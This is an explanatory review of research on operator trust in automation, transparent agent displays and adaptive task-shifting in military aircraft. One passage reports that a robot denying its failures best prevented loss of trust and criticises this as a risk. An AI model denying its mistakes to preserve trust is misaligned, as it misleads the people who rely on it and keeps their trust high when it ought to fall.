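where T is trust, P is the machine's latest performance, and a is the share of earlier trust that carries over. If a is 0.8, a fault that costs 20 points of trust at once still costs about 13 points two steps later. Lee and See report that such an equation accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in operators' reliance.

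Trust and use also reinforce each other. An operator who distrusts an automatic controller leaves it off, so never sees what it can do and has no reason to trust it more. A slightly more trusting colleague switches it on, watches it succeed and relies on it more. Small initial differences in trust can thus push people towards fully manual or fully automatic control. The effect depends on which stage of the task the machine automates. An air defence operator can check a computer's labels against the radar data without acting on them, but can learn little about how well automatic firing works while it is off.

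A failure usually lowers trust more than a success raises it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a delivery robot at 65.3 before it started work. Their rating rose 11.2 points to 76.5 after the robot succeeded, then fell 19.5 points to 57.0 after a staged failure. Trust rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face, but these figures alone cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of time.

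Bayesian estimators treat trust as a belief that people revise after each task. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents trust after each task as a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). Successes raise α and failures raise β. Suppose, with invented weights, that a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 3 to β. Someone at α = 10 and β = 2 has an average trust of 0.83, which one failure cuts to 0.67. It then takes fifteen successes in a row to restore it. Someone who has seen many more successes, at α = 100 and β = 2, falls only from 0.98 to 0.95 after the same failure. The model can therefore represent a veteran who keeps trusting a machine after a fault that would sharply lower a recruit's trust, which is dangerous if the fault is a sign that the machine has changed.

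People differ in how their trust responds to a machine's performance. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated robot swarm searching for 30 survivors while doing subtractions and reporting each change in their trust. They fitted an equation like Lee and Moray's, with separate values for periods when the swarm did better or worse than its earlier record. About 59 per cent of participants fell into a group they call ambivalent, 33 per cent were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 per cent were the reverse. Even in the ambivalent group, a drop below the earlier record moved trust nearly three times as much as an equal rise above it.

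The labels need some caution because Williams and colleagues grouped people by how long their trust lasted, not by how they responded to performance. In the group that lost trust quickly, the fitted response to performance is negative, which taken literally means that better results lowered trust. Still, the models fitted to groups had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone, so a machine that used one average profile would estimate trust wrongly for many of its crew.

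Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, inferred trust from behaviour. While busy with another task, participants chose each time whether to send a robot out alone or steer it by hand, and the inferred trust matched the trust they reported. After a failure, long explanations were best at repairing trust, and denying the failure was best at preventing its loss. The second result points to a risk in managing a crew's trust, since a machine that denies its mistakes may keep that trust high when it ought to fall.

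Crews also learn from one another. *TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and robots. In its experiment, pairs of participants searched for threats over 15 sessions, each with their own drone. After each session, they exchanged trust scores and revised their opinion of the drone the other had used. Similarly, if a system performed badly one night in one battery of a battalion, crews in the other batteries could trust it less even if they had seen no fault.

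### Misses and false alarms

A model with one trust value and one weight for failure predicts that a false alarm and a missed threat lower trust equally, and that the operator then uses the machine less in every respect. Studies of warning systems suggested instead that false alarms make people less ready to act on an alarm (compliance), while misses make them less ready to assume all is well when the alarm is silent (reliance). Dixon and Wickens examined this in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), using two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone while searching for targets and monitoring its systems.

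It was unclear whether misses and false alarms had different effects because they changed people's trust differently, or only because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two errors equally noticeable. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones in a simulation with a collision avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both. Participants complied more often with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more often on the aid that was prone to false alarms.

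A model with a single trust value therefore matches participants' trust ratings but not their behaviour. Participants behaved more as if they trusted the aid's alarms and its silence separately, as the quiet-day example recommends, because alarms and silence there deserve very different trust. In his slides *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, adds that trust grew during the experiment only when the aid made no errors. He also concedes that error rates of about 30 per cent are unrealistically high. A crew whose warning receiver errs once a month may have too few errors of either kind to learn from.

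The result means that military designers who set an alarm threshold are also choosing how crews will behave. A lower threshold catches more missiles but produces more false alarms, and crews will start to hesitate over real ones. A higher threshold misses more missiles, so crews watch the sky themselves and neglect other work. Accepting more false alarms is easier to justify where acting on one uses up a few flares than where it leads to the loss of an aircraft.

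One unreliable machine may also lower trust in others. Lee and Moray found that a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar, separate ones. But *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), a master's thesis from the same laboratory as the collision avoidance study, found that when participants monitored two drones at once, a low-reliability drone reduced their trust in and use of a perfectly reliable one. Lee and See suggest that how far people trust each machine separately depends on the information they receive and their goals, and busy operators may have judged the two drones as one system.

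### Whether reported trust drives behaviour

The main criticism of these models is that people's reported trust may not cause their behaviour. In Yamani's analysis, trust explained part of the effect of errors on compliance, but not their effect on reliance. US Army aviators' trust ratings did not predict how they used automation in a simulated multitask flight. The 60 to 86 per cent that Lee and See report is weaker evidence than it looks, because people tend to keep doing what they were already doing, which makes reliance easy to predict whatever causes it. Using a machine also builds trust in it, so a correlation between the two does not show which came first.

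Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that trust, the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task all affect how much people depend on automation that is always present, while a small body of research suggests a different pattern when people turn it on and off themselves. A trust rating collected with an always-on warning light may therefore be of little use in predicting when a pilot will engage an autopilot.

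If the criticism is right, a display or training course that makes soldiers' trust ratings match a machine's reliability may not change how they behave in action. Calibrated trust would still matter for slower decisions, such as whether a commander takes a system on a mission. For decisions made in seconds, designers would have to test behaviour directly, by planting errors and counting how often crews accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

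A crew can match its reliance to a machine's average reliability and still perform poorly. Suppose a computer labels tracks friendly or hostile and is right 90 per cent of the time. A crew that accepts a random 90 per cent of the labels and reverses the rest will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, worse than if it had accepted every label. To beat the computer, the crew has to tell which labels are wrong.

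## Laboratory experiments on displays that explain the machine's plans

A display that shows how a machine reached its answer, for example which cues produced a "hostile" label, gives the operator a better chance of noticing a mistake. Researchers call this quality "agent transparency". An agent is software that pursues a goal with some independence, such as a route planner or the program that drives a robot. The US Army Research Laboratory and its collaborators have run many of the experiments on transparency, using simulated robots and drones.

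### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presented the SAT model, which is behind most of these experiments. The paper defines transparency as an interface's ability to help an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model's three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and predicting). Level 1 shows the agent's current state, goal and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan and the constraints on it. Level 3 adds the expected results, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

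Chen and colleagues also collected design ideas for such screens, several of which can be combined in a drone planner. Suppose an operator has to send one of several drones to inspect a bridge. At level 1, the operator sees a map with the drones' positions, speed and fuel, and a dashed line for the route the software proposes. The line turns solid once the operator approves the route.

At level 2 the map shows larger icons for drones that could arrive sooner and faint icons for drones without a suitable camera, so the operator can see why the software did not choose the nearest one. A grid of coloured blocks shows how much fuel each task would use, with a red line at the point where the drone must refuel. At level 3 a timeline shows how long each task should take, and the route is drawn with a wide margin where the drone may stray from it. A colour-coded list marks the weather report red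 because it is hours old.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time could decide without level 2, using only the proposed action (level 1) and its expected result (level 3). Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, points out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

Transparency should lower operators' trust in an agent when it reveals that the agent is unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore judge a display by how often operators accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. They also list a less obvious error, in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. An experiment that offers only two plans cannot reveal this error, since rejecting one plan means taking the other.

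Level 3 is the hardest to design because people read probabilities badly. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, although it raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics or ranges over bare numbers. They cite an air traffic control experiment in which drawing the uncertainty around speed and heading helped people more than showing a probability, even when the probability came with an explanation of the logic behind it. Adding the projected flight path to that display did not significantly improve accuracy.

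### Choosing between two plans

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with college students who directed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a backup. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made the recommended plan the wrong choice. The students received four messages before each mission, two of which mattered to the decision.

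At the lowest level, the screen showed only the basic plan. The middle level added the factors behind it, such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, in a text box and in a wheel with a wedge for each factor. At the highest level, the wedge or vehicle icon turned transparent where the estimate was doubtful, and a line of text explained the doubt, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

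The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's account of the results, and the other two are calculated from them. The third gives the share of all missions in which the students chose correctly. The fourth gives how reliable the agent would have to be for accepting every recommendation to beat the students' own choices. This threshold is v/(1 − u + v), where u is the share of right recommendations the students accepted and v is the share of wrong ones they rejected.

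| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct choices overall | Agent reliability at which blind acceptance does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 70% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% | 84% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 88% |

A student who accepted every recommendation would have chosen correctly in only 62.5 per cent of missions, so the students did better than the agent whichever display they used. The reasons produced nearly all the gain in accepting right plans. The uncertainty information added only 2 points to that gain, which was not significant, but it added 14 points to the rejection of wrong plans. The gain in rejecting wrong plans is more valuable to a crew because it means catching more of the machine's errors.

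The last column suggests that the result may not apply to a more accurate agent. If the students had kept the same habits with an agent that was right 95 per cent of the time, even those with the fullest display would have chosen correctly in about 89 per cent of missions, fewer than if they had accepted everything the agent proposed. They would probably have adapted by accepting more often, but the experiment can't show whether they would still have caught the rare error. The arithmetic, like the reliance rule, counts every mistake as equally bad.

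As the display grew fuller, the students did not take longer to decide or report more workload, and an objective measure of workload did not rise either. Earlier studies had found such increases. Trust rose with transparency, although the agent was wrong equally often at every level. This looks like poor calibration, but Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, suggest that people may come to trust an agent's ability to know its limitations. On the questionnaire, ratings rose for the agent's ability to suggest decisions, even though its suggestions were wrong in three out of eight missions, and stayed level for its ability to analyse information. This could mean that the students trusted the recommendations more, or that they valued recommendations whose weak points they could see.

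Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the recommendations was always accurate. The students therefore never saw a false reason for a wrong plan, which a failed sensor or an enemy decoy could easily produce. They also had messages that the agent had not taken into account, and some of their success came from this outside evidence, as it can for the air defence operator who telephones a neighbouring unit.

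Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a changed interface and separated the forecast from its uncertainty, which Mercado's most detailed display had combined. They moved the explanations below the map and presented them with text and sliding bars. The simplest display included the agent's reasons. The next added a forecast of how well each plan would do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. The fullest also showed an uncertainty and the agent's assumption about it. In one mission, for example, the length of a search was uncertain and the agent assumed a quick find.

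Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that performance was again best with the fullest display and that workload did not rise. This time, though, the students took longer to decide as the display grew fuller. They also trusted the agent's analysis of information more, whereas Mercado had found no change. An early evaluation of the interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), found that usability appeared to fall when the screen portrayed uncertainty, while performance rose. Bhaskara could not tell whether these early results were statistically significant because the report left out the details. If the pattern is real, armies that choose displays by asking soldiers which one they prefer may pass over displays that improve performance.

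### A robot that shows its plans to a squad

Unlike a planner at a desk, an infantry soldier has only moments to look at a screen. Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues studied this problem using the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies to a rally point. Its display uses small icons that a soldier should be able to read at a glance. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while monitoring the robot through the display. Each participant used four versions of the display.

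The simplest version showed the robot's location, resources and goal, and its software's estimate of what the squad was doing. The second added the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time or saving resources. The third added a forecast of how severely the action would drain the robot's resources, shown as one to three red blocks. The fourth added uncertainty. For example, one solid block beside a faint one meant that the drain would be at least low and might be moderate. A wide, faint zone around a hazard's icon meant that the hazard's position was uncertain.

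The researchers paused the simulation when the robot met an obstacle and asked participants about its status, its reasons and what would happen next. Participants answered questions about its status equally well with all four displays. They understood the robot's reasons better with the forecast display than with the one that gave its motives but no forecast, and they predicted its future state better with the forecast display than with either simpler one. The differences were modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers about the robot's reasons.

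Oddly, the forecasts helped people understand the machine's reasons better than a display of the reasons alone did. Perhaps a reason such as "save resources" means little until people see how much the alternative would use. Adding uncertainty brought no further improvement. Trust was highest with the forecast display and fell slightly, but not significantly, when the display also showed uncertainty. Workload did not differ between the displays. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also report that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

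These experiments measured understanding and attitudes. Participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's plans, so the results do not show whether people who understand the robot better also rely on it more wisely. No other study in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness. The others assume that explanations work by improving what the operator knows, but they measured only the operator's decisions.

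### Convoy routes and complacency

Other experiments in the Army programme suggest that explanations can also do harm. Julia Wright and colleagues worked with RoboLeader, an agent that stands between one operator and a team of robots. An earlier study had found that people tended to accept its output uncritically when it ran at a high level of autonomy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats this as complacency caused by automation and examines whether explaining the agent's suggestions makes operators more careful.

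Participants guided a convoy of crewed and robotic vehicles through a simulated town while answering messages from their command and watching for threats. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. Some reports gave only the recommendation, others added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the most detailed also gave the age of the information, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants knew about conditions on the original route but nothing about the proposed one. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, they chose routes better and behaved less complacently when the report gave a reason, and their workload did not rise. When the report also gave the age of the information, performance fell back to roughly what it had been with no explanation. Bhaskara adds that participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the reason alone than with either of the other reports.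 They rejected right recommendations equally often with all three reports, so the reason made them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

Participants were helped most by the display that gave only the reason, but they trusted RoboLeader less in that condition than when it also gave the age of the information. They also rated its usability lowest with the reason alone. Choosing a design by trust or satisfaction ratings alone would therefore have meant rejecting the most helpful display.

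In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the explanations no longer helped people in general. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when the reports included reasons, whether or not the reports also gave the age of the information. Without reasons, the two groups were equally complacent. Complacent people may have relied on the reasons instead of comparing the routes themselves, while the others checked them, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

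In 2015 Wright had also run two simpler experiments, in which participants chose routes for a squad on foot. The simplest map coloured each stretch by the energy or time it needed. Fuller versions added the reasoning in text and a bar graph, and the fullest also included a forecast of each choice's effect on total resources. In the first experiment, the squad's use of resources did not differ between displays. In the second, the squad had a robot that needed fuel and battery power. Participants with the simplest display used the most fuel, and those with the reasoning alone used less than those who also had the forecast. Battery use did not differ. Participants with the fuller displays also spent longer at each checkpoint.

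### Where the results agree

Bhaskara's review covers five studies, all from the Army laboratory and its collaborators. Its most consistent finding is that people make better decisions when the display gives reasons for the machine's plans. Adding further information sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The results differ partly because the researchers used "transparency" to mean different things.

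| Study | What came after the basic display | Display with the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado | Reasons, then uncertainty | Reasons and uncertainty |
| Stowers | Forecast, then uncertainty and assumptions (reasons already present) | Everything |
| Selkowitz | Motive, then forecast, then uncertainty | Motive and forecast |
| Wright, convoy with one known route | Reason, then age of the information | Reason alone |
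| Wright, squad on foot with a robot | Reasons, then forecast | Reasons alone, for fuel |

The "high transparency" condition meant a statement of uncertainty in one study, a forecast in another and the age of a report in a third. An average across the five studies would hide these differences. The outcome measures also differed, with correct answers to questions in Selkowitz's study, correct decisions in the plan-choice studies, and fuel in the squad study.

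Most of the Army studies found no rise in workload. Outside the programme, *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* found that more transparent agents lowered workload and improved situation awareness and performance in a simulation with an assistant for assigning uncrewed vehicles and a system that holds a ship in position. Results from tasks closer to combat are less favourable. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Helldin in which people classified targets with an automated aid. Information about the aid's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors led to more correct classifications and more trust, but also to slower decisions and higher workload. Transparent displays also raised workload in a 2025 experiment with US Army aviators.

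In her slides *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chen (2021) sums up the research on her model more favourably, as showing better performance without more workload. This fairly describes the plan-choice studies but leaves out Wright's results, in which the fullest explanation did no better than none. Chen does acknowledge that uncertainty information has inconsistent effects on trust and that an agent's reliability may affect trust more than its transparency does.

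### Why more information does not always help

Clutter explains some of the mixed results. Every added item takes time to find and read, and an operator who can't take in the whole screen may give up on it and accept the recommendation. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that packed five kinds of evidence about trust into a single symbol by varying its panels, colours and positions. They object that users would have to memorise too many combinations, and that symbols with different meanings could differ in only one small detail. Stowers's students took longer with the fuller displays, which is consistent with clutter. Clutter is a weaker explanation for Wright's convoy result, because the harmful addition was a single short phrase.

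The phrase about the age of the report was also ambiguous, because fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or spread, and nothing in the message helped the participants decide which. By contrast, the uncertainty in Mercado's display was about a named factor, such as the effect of fog on speed, which the students could weigh against what they knew. Information may therefore help when it concerns something the operator can check or reason about, whatever its level in the SAT model. An experiment could test this by giving participants both the age of the report and a forecast of how fast the fog was moving.

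Time pressure could make a useful display harmful, but Bhaskara observes that the studies had not established whether time pressure or extra workload would cancel the benefits of transparency. Where time is short, designers can try to make the explanation quicker to read rather than remove it. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Rovira in which coloured markings showed how reliable each piece of information behind a scheduling aid was. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had these markings than among people who had the aid without them.

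Explanations may also persuade an operator to accept a bad plan. The software that makes a plan also forecasts its success, so the forecast repeats the software's mistakes. If the software has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile, its forecast of where the "missile" will land adds detail to the error and may make it more convincing. Chen's slides cite a 2021 Australian experiment suggesting that forecasts can lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. Wording can also affect trust. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, found that a critical framing of the agent's communication raised operators' trust at every level of transparency, and most strongly when the display explained little.

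Some of the advice in the SAT report carries the same risk. Chen and colleagues recommend that military displays present outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, citing research showing that people gamble more when they think in terms of losses. But a 95 per cent chance of hitting an enemy missile and a 5 per cent chance of killing an allied crew can describe the same shot, and an operator who sees only the first figure may check less carefully. For a decision to fire, showing both figures would be safer, even if it makes operators hesitate more often.

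Operators also need a way to act on what the display shows. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe an agent that shows the three constraints it planned around. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters and tells the agent to ignore it. The explanation lets the operator see that the plan could be better, and the control lets the operator correct it rather than accept or discard it. The researchers extended the SAT model in 2018 to cover this two-way exchange and planned to add such controls to the Autonomous Squad Member. The experiments described here mostly tested what people learned from the machine, and the benefit of letting them correct its reasoning was still only proposed.

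The results are also limited because Mercado's and Stowers's participants were college students. Trained operators would know more about what can go wrong, so they might need less explanation, or notice more in it. Nationality may matter too. In an experiment described in Chen's slides, transparency affected how far participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey followed a planning agent, but by different amounts in each group. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that explained nothing. An allied force that buys the same system for several armies may need to test its displays and training separately in each.

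## Experiments on shifting tasks between aircrew and automation during a mission

In the experiments on transparent displays, people judged a machine's plans while the division of tasks stayed fixed. Aircrews may need that division to change within minutes, because a quiet transit can turn into an attack with little warning. Adaptive automation, which reassigns tasks itself, could relieve a crew that is too busy to delegate. Researchers have been trying to build it for military pilots since the 1980s. Most of the evidence on how pilots respond to it comes from simulators.

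### The adaptive loop

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, describes adaptive automation as a loop of three steps. The system first monitors the pilot and the flight. Heart rhythm, pupil size, the brain's electrical activity and the pattern of a pilot's glances can all change with mental effort, and the phase of the mission adds context, since a landing demands more than level flight. A model then estimates workload from this information. Finally, the system takes over a task when the estimate rises above an upper threshold, and returns one when it falls below a lower threshold so that the pilot doesn't become bored and stop paying attention.

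Each handoff changes the workload that the system is measuring, and this feedback can make the loop oscillate. Take an invented workload scale from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 65 and 40, and a pilot at 70. If the system takes over a task that accounts for 20 points, workload falls to 50 and the new arrangement holds. If it takes over a task worth 35 points, workload falls to 35, so the system returns the task, workload climbs back to 70 and the cycle starts again. The arrangement is stable only if

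W − D ≥ G,

where W is the pilot's workload without help, D is the relief that the handoff brings and G is the lower threshold. The Army laboratory's software picks the task whose automation it expects to help most, which is also the choice most likely to overshoot. Designers can widen the gap between the thresholds, set a minimum time between handoffs, or make the system predict the pilot's workload after a return before it returns anything.

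A system that shifts tasks based on physiological signals can also act at a bad moment. Suppose a missile warning sounds, the pilot turns hard and releases flares, and the danger passes in twenty seconds. A system that averages its signals over half a minute may cross its threshold only afterwards, and take over the radio just as the pilot starts to report the attack. The signals are also ambiguous, because a racing heart may come from fear or physical strain, and a pilot's heart rate may stay low because the pilot has not noticed the threat. A system that interprets the low rate as spare capacity will give the pilot more to do. Vogl and colleagues consider it technically infeasible for now to turn raw physiological signals into dependable handoffs, so their experiment used a model of the tasks instead of sensors.

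### The Pilot's Associate programmes

The first large programmes relied more on knowledge of the mission than on physiological measurements of the pilot. In the 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the Pilot's Associate, software meant to help a combat pilot as a capable colleague would. *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate* (Merkel, 1987) described plans to test it in a flight simulator and considered how the technology might be used in helicopters. The US Army later funded a helicopter version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, under a five-year, $80 million contract.

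*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999), written with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, explains how the helicopter software inferred what the crew was trying to do, a process called crew intent estimation. Before take-off, the software held a network of the tasks in the mission plan. In flight, it compared the crew's actions with that network. A crew under small-arms fire that no sensor could detect might swerve, swing a weapon round and call on the radio. From this pattern, the software would infer that the crew was reacting to an enemy. It would then rearrange the cockpit screens, for example by replacing navigation symbols with threat symbols and zooming in on the danger.

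The design also let the software assign tasks, but only in ways the pilots had approved beforehand. The task of reporting an enemy sighting could go to the copilot, to the automation with the copilot's approval, or to the automation alone.

If the software misjudged the crew's intent, it could remove information they needed, so the designers gave the pilots a way to correct it. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed, in text, the software's estimate of the mission context and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the software itself. A pilot could press a button to reject the estimate and enter another. In a similar, more recent civil project, the German aerospace centre DLR (2025) ran simulator tests with 19 airline pilots on a display that shows pending tasks, assigns them to pilot or machine, and lets the pilot change the assignment.

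In early 1998 four crews of two pilots flew the Army's associate in a full mission simulator with threats, wingmen and a staffed operations centre. After about two weeks of training, each crew flew two missions of an hour or more with the associate and two with the same advanced sensors and automation but no associate. Workload ratings averaged 46 out of 100 with the associate and 57 without it, a significant difference. The pilots reported that the software occasionally inferred that they were reacting to the enemy when they meant to fly past. They could have switched off any of its display functions, but none of the eight did. They also rated the four correction buttons as considerably useful, which may help explain why they tolerated the errors.

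The trial provides little evidence about shifting tasks, however. Lacking time and money, the designers left automatic task allocation out of the simulator and built intent estimation only for contact with the enemy. The eight pilots accepted software that rearranged their screens, but the trial did not test whether they would accept software that took over their tasks. The results are also subjective, because Miller published them before the team had finished analysing performance. The Army planned flight demonstrations from July 1998. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) describes a later Army test in which the pilot of a Black Hawk helicopter selected the autonomy, could redirect it at any time, and saw its status and intent on the displays.

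In an experiment published in 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory had people control simulated drones while a neural network estimated their workload from physiological signals. Software gave help when the estimate was high. People performed better with this system than with no help or with help at random times. The second comparison matters more because it shows that the timing of the help was useful. Triggers set for each person worked better than a trigger based on the group's average, so a squadron would probably have to tune such a system to every pilot. The signals are also noisier when they come from a pilot in a vibrating helicopter than from a volunteer seated at a simulator.

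### The Munich associate

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich built an associate that takes over tasks. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, tested it with military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The commander of a transport helicopter directed several reconnaissance drones from the cockpit, which left the other pilot with more of the work of running the helicopter.

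The software estimates each pilot's workload from the tasks the pilot is doing, which it infers from gaze, control inputs and speech. It looks up how heavily each task draws on eight mental resources, such as taking in spatial information by eye or responding by hand, and raises the estimate when two tasks compete for the same resource. It applies the same calculation to upcoming tasks in the mission plan, so it can forecast a workload peak before the pilot shows any physical sign of strain. It evaluates whether to intervene when it forecasts a peak, when a pilot has neglected a planned task, or when something unforeseen happens, such as a threat to a drone.

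The software adjusts its help to what the crew can still manage. If the pilots have missed a problem but have the capacity to deal with it, an on-screen message directs their attention to it. If they have no capacity left, the software simplifies the work, for example by offering a button that carries out a ready-made solution or by raising the level of automation. It takes over the task only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. A synthetic voice then announces what the software has done, as a human colleague would.

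One pilot took off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. The helicopter was so heavily loaded that the pilot had to exceed its normal power limit, and the planned route turned sharply soon after take-off. The pilot was flying the take-off and checking the helicopter's position on the map, and had not run the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the electronic warfare system. The software classified the situation as a workload peak and completed the checklist itself. The pilot later rated the help 6 out of 7 for both support and timing.

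Brand and Schulte reviewed 45 such interventions with the crews. The pilots found 87 per cent of them useful and considered the kind of help suitable in 93 per cent, but clearly understood which kind of help they were getting in only 78 per cent. Brand and Schulte report that the associate several times prevented the total loss of the helicopter, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. They suggest announcing changes in the division of tasks in advance.

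The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, and they did not vary the system or set out to test hypotheses. The near misses are hard to interpret because no missions were flown without the associate for comparison. A pilot might have lowered the gear a second later without help, or might have forgotten it because the software had caught earlier omissions. In the second case, the associate was partly correcting errors it had encouraged. Its reliance on a plan is also a weakness in combat, because it can mistake a task the crew deliberately dropped under fire for one they forgot. The correction buttons in the Army helicopter addressed that problem.

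*Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness* describes a system that uses a pilot's gaze to estimate how far the pilot's picture of the situation differs from the real one. When the difference for an important item passes a threshold, the system changes the display or gives an alert. It improved performance in situations where pilots could not predict a change. Unlike a workload measure, this trigger would detect when a calm pilot has missed a threat.

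Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared ways of sharing control in a simulated Rafale fighter in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, a preliminary study. Participants attacked ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missiles, either without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with software that recommended taking over and waited for their consent. On average, missed strikes fell from 33 per cent without help to 12.5 per cent with the autopilot and 8.3 per cent with the recommendations, and workload ratings fell from 14.4 to 13.4 and 12.6 out of 20. But every participant flew the modes in that order, twice, on the same basic mission, so practice may explain part of the gain. The recommending software could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, while the autopilot handled only height and heading, so the study cannot separate the effect of the recommendations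 from that of the extra ability.

### Who decides on the handoff

Vogl and colleagues separated how much the automation shows the pilot from who makes the handoff, two choices that earlier systems had combined. Twenty-four rated Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation: keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, balancing fuel between tanks, answering radio calls addressed to them, and turning off warning lights.

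A computer model had scored the mental demand of all 192 possible combinations of subtasks, and the software used these scores in place of heart or brain signals. When the predicted workload rose above the upper threshold, the software chose a task to automate, and when it fell below the lower threshold, the software chose one to return to manual control. The automation was deliberately limited to scoring about 80 per cent on most tasks, so automating everything was not always the best policy.

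Each aviator flew four ten-minute blocks. With the transparent display, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the pilot adjust the software's decision-making to some extent. With the opaque display, the pilot saw only the automation switches. In the voluntary blocks, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced blocks, the software made the handoffs and the pilot could not refuse or start any. From time to time the simulation froze and the aviators answered questions about the situation.

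Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002) and that voluntary handoffs improved situation awareness, especially comprehension (both p < .001), and trust (p = .002). Transparency alone did not significantly raise trust (p = .098). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default in Army aircraft, transparent displays for training or when the pilot asks for them, and forced takeovers for emergencies.

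The averages below support only part of this. Vogl and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload or more trust. The table undoes that reversal, so a higher performance score means better performance.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the block (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
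| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

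The p value of .002 for workload comes from a test that combined ten measures. It indicates that the two displays differed, but only the separate measures can show in which direction. After correction for multiple tests, the displays did not differ on any workload rating, pupil measure or heart measure. They did differ on multitasking efficiency and on the warning lights. The averages for both are better with the transparent display, yet Vogl and colleagues describe both as worse. Either the table or the interpretation probably has a sign reversed, so the p value is much weaker support for the claim that transparency raised workload than it appears.

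The projection results have the same problem. The aviators predicted what would come next far better with the transparent display, yet the paper's summary reports better projection with the opaque one. Comprehension was better with the opaque display, mostly when handoffs were forced. Both results also depend on which questions the aviators were asked. One projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is a poor measure of whether a pilot could predict an enemy's movements.

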